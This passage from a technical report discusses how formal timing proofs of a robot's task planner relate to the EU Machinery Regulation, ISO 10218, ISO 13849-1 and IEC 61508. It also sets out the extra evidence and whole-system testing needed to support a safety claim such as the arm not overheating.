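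European law requires a risk assessment and technical documentation, though not a safety case by that name. As adopted in 2023, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from January 20, 2027. Under the regulation, neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer could include a timing proof in the documentation as evidence about the logic. However, most platform models in this field describe working hardware. A proof covers faults only if the model includes them, for example as a transition to a state in which the camera no longer responds.

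The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose two parts appeared in new editions in 2025. It requires safety functions, such as stopping the robot or limiting its speed, to meet specified levels of reliability. Manufacturers often use ISO 13849-1 to show that their robots meet these levels. At its performance level d, for instance, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below one in a million per hour. A timed automaton contains no failure rates, so a proof about it cannot establish such a level.

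The proof can still support the claim that the software's logic is correct. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends formal proof for its higher safety levels. Its 2010 edition distinguishes tools that could fail to reveal an error from tools that could put one into the running system. UPPAAL belongs to the first group when it only checks a finished controller. Taptenc would belong to the second because the robot carries out the schedule it produces. The manufacturer would therefore need stronger evidence that Taptenc works correctly.

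Many platform constraints have little to do with safety. A camera that is ready too late, for example, usually just spoils a grasp. If a constraint protects people, a manufacturer would normally add a safeguard that does not depend on the planner. For the robot that may carry a heavy object for at most two minutes, the planner can schedule the put action in time, while a separate temperature monitor makes the arm lower its load if the arm gets too hot. The proof then gives a reason to expect that the monitor will rarely intervene, but the safety of people nearby depends on the monitor.

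The claim that the arm does not overheat would need at least the following evidence in addition to the proof:

| Premise | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The model covers the hardware | Heating and cooling tests with the heaviest load in the warmest permitted room |
| The constraint says what was meant | A review of example runs, and a search for runs with unwanted states |
| The start is known | A temperature check before the first lift |
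| Actions have their modeled effects | Measured failure rates, and a sensor that confirms that the gripper is empty |
| Timing errors are small enough | Measured reaction times, and a second proof with widened guards |
| The software is correct | An independent check of the schedule or of the proof |

### Testing the assumptions one by one

Defenders of formal proofs can argue that every robot depends on assumptions like these, and that a proof at least makes them explicit, even if the list can make the proof look weak. A robot that has completed a thousand test runs also relies on a fast enough camera, but the test report may omit this.

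An engineer can test an explicit assumption separately, for example by measuring whether the camera is always ready in less than four seconds, and the robot can keep checking this during operation. If the limit is wrong, the engineer can change one number in the model and repeat the proofs that use it. De Wulf and colleagues deliberately keep their model of the computer simple so that it covers any computer that meets a few performance limits. The engineer then has to measure the loop and the clock only once for each computer, not for each plan.

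Testing each listed assumption separately is useful, but it can miss assumptions that fail together. On a hot day, the processor may slow down and the camera may need longer to start. If engineers test the camera with a cool processor and the processor with a cool camera, both may stay within their limits. Separate tests also cannot reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. The camera automaton, for example, has no state for a dirty lens.

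Engineers therefore still need to test the complete robot under realistic conditions. These tests are more informative with the model, because a program can compare every recorded run against it. If the camera once takes 4.3 seconds to start and the grasp succeeds anyway, an ordinary test passes, but the comparison shows that one of the premises is false.
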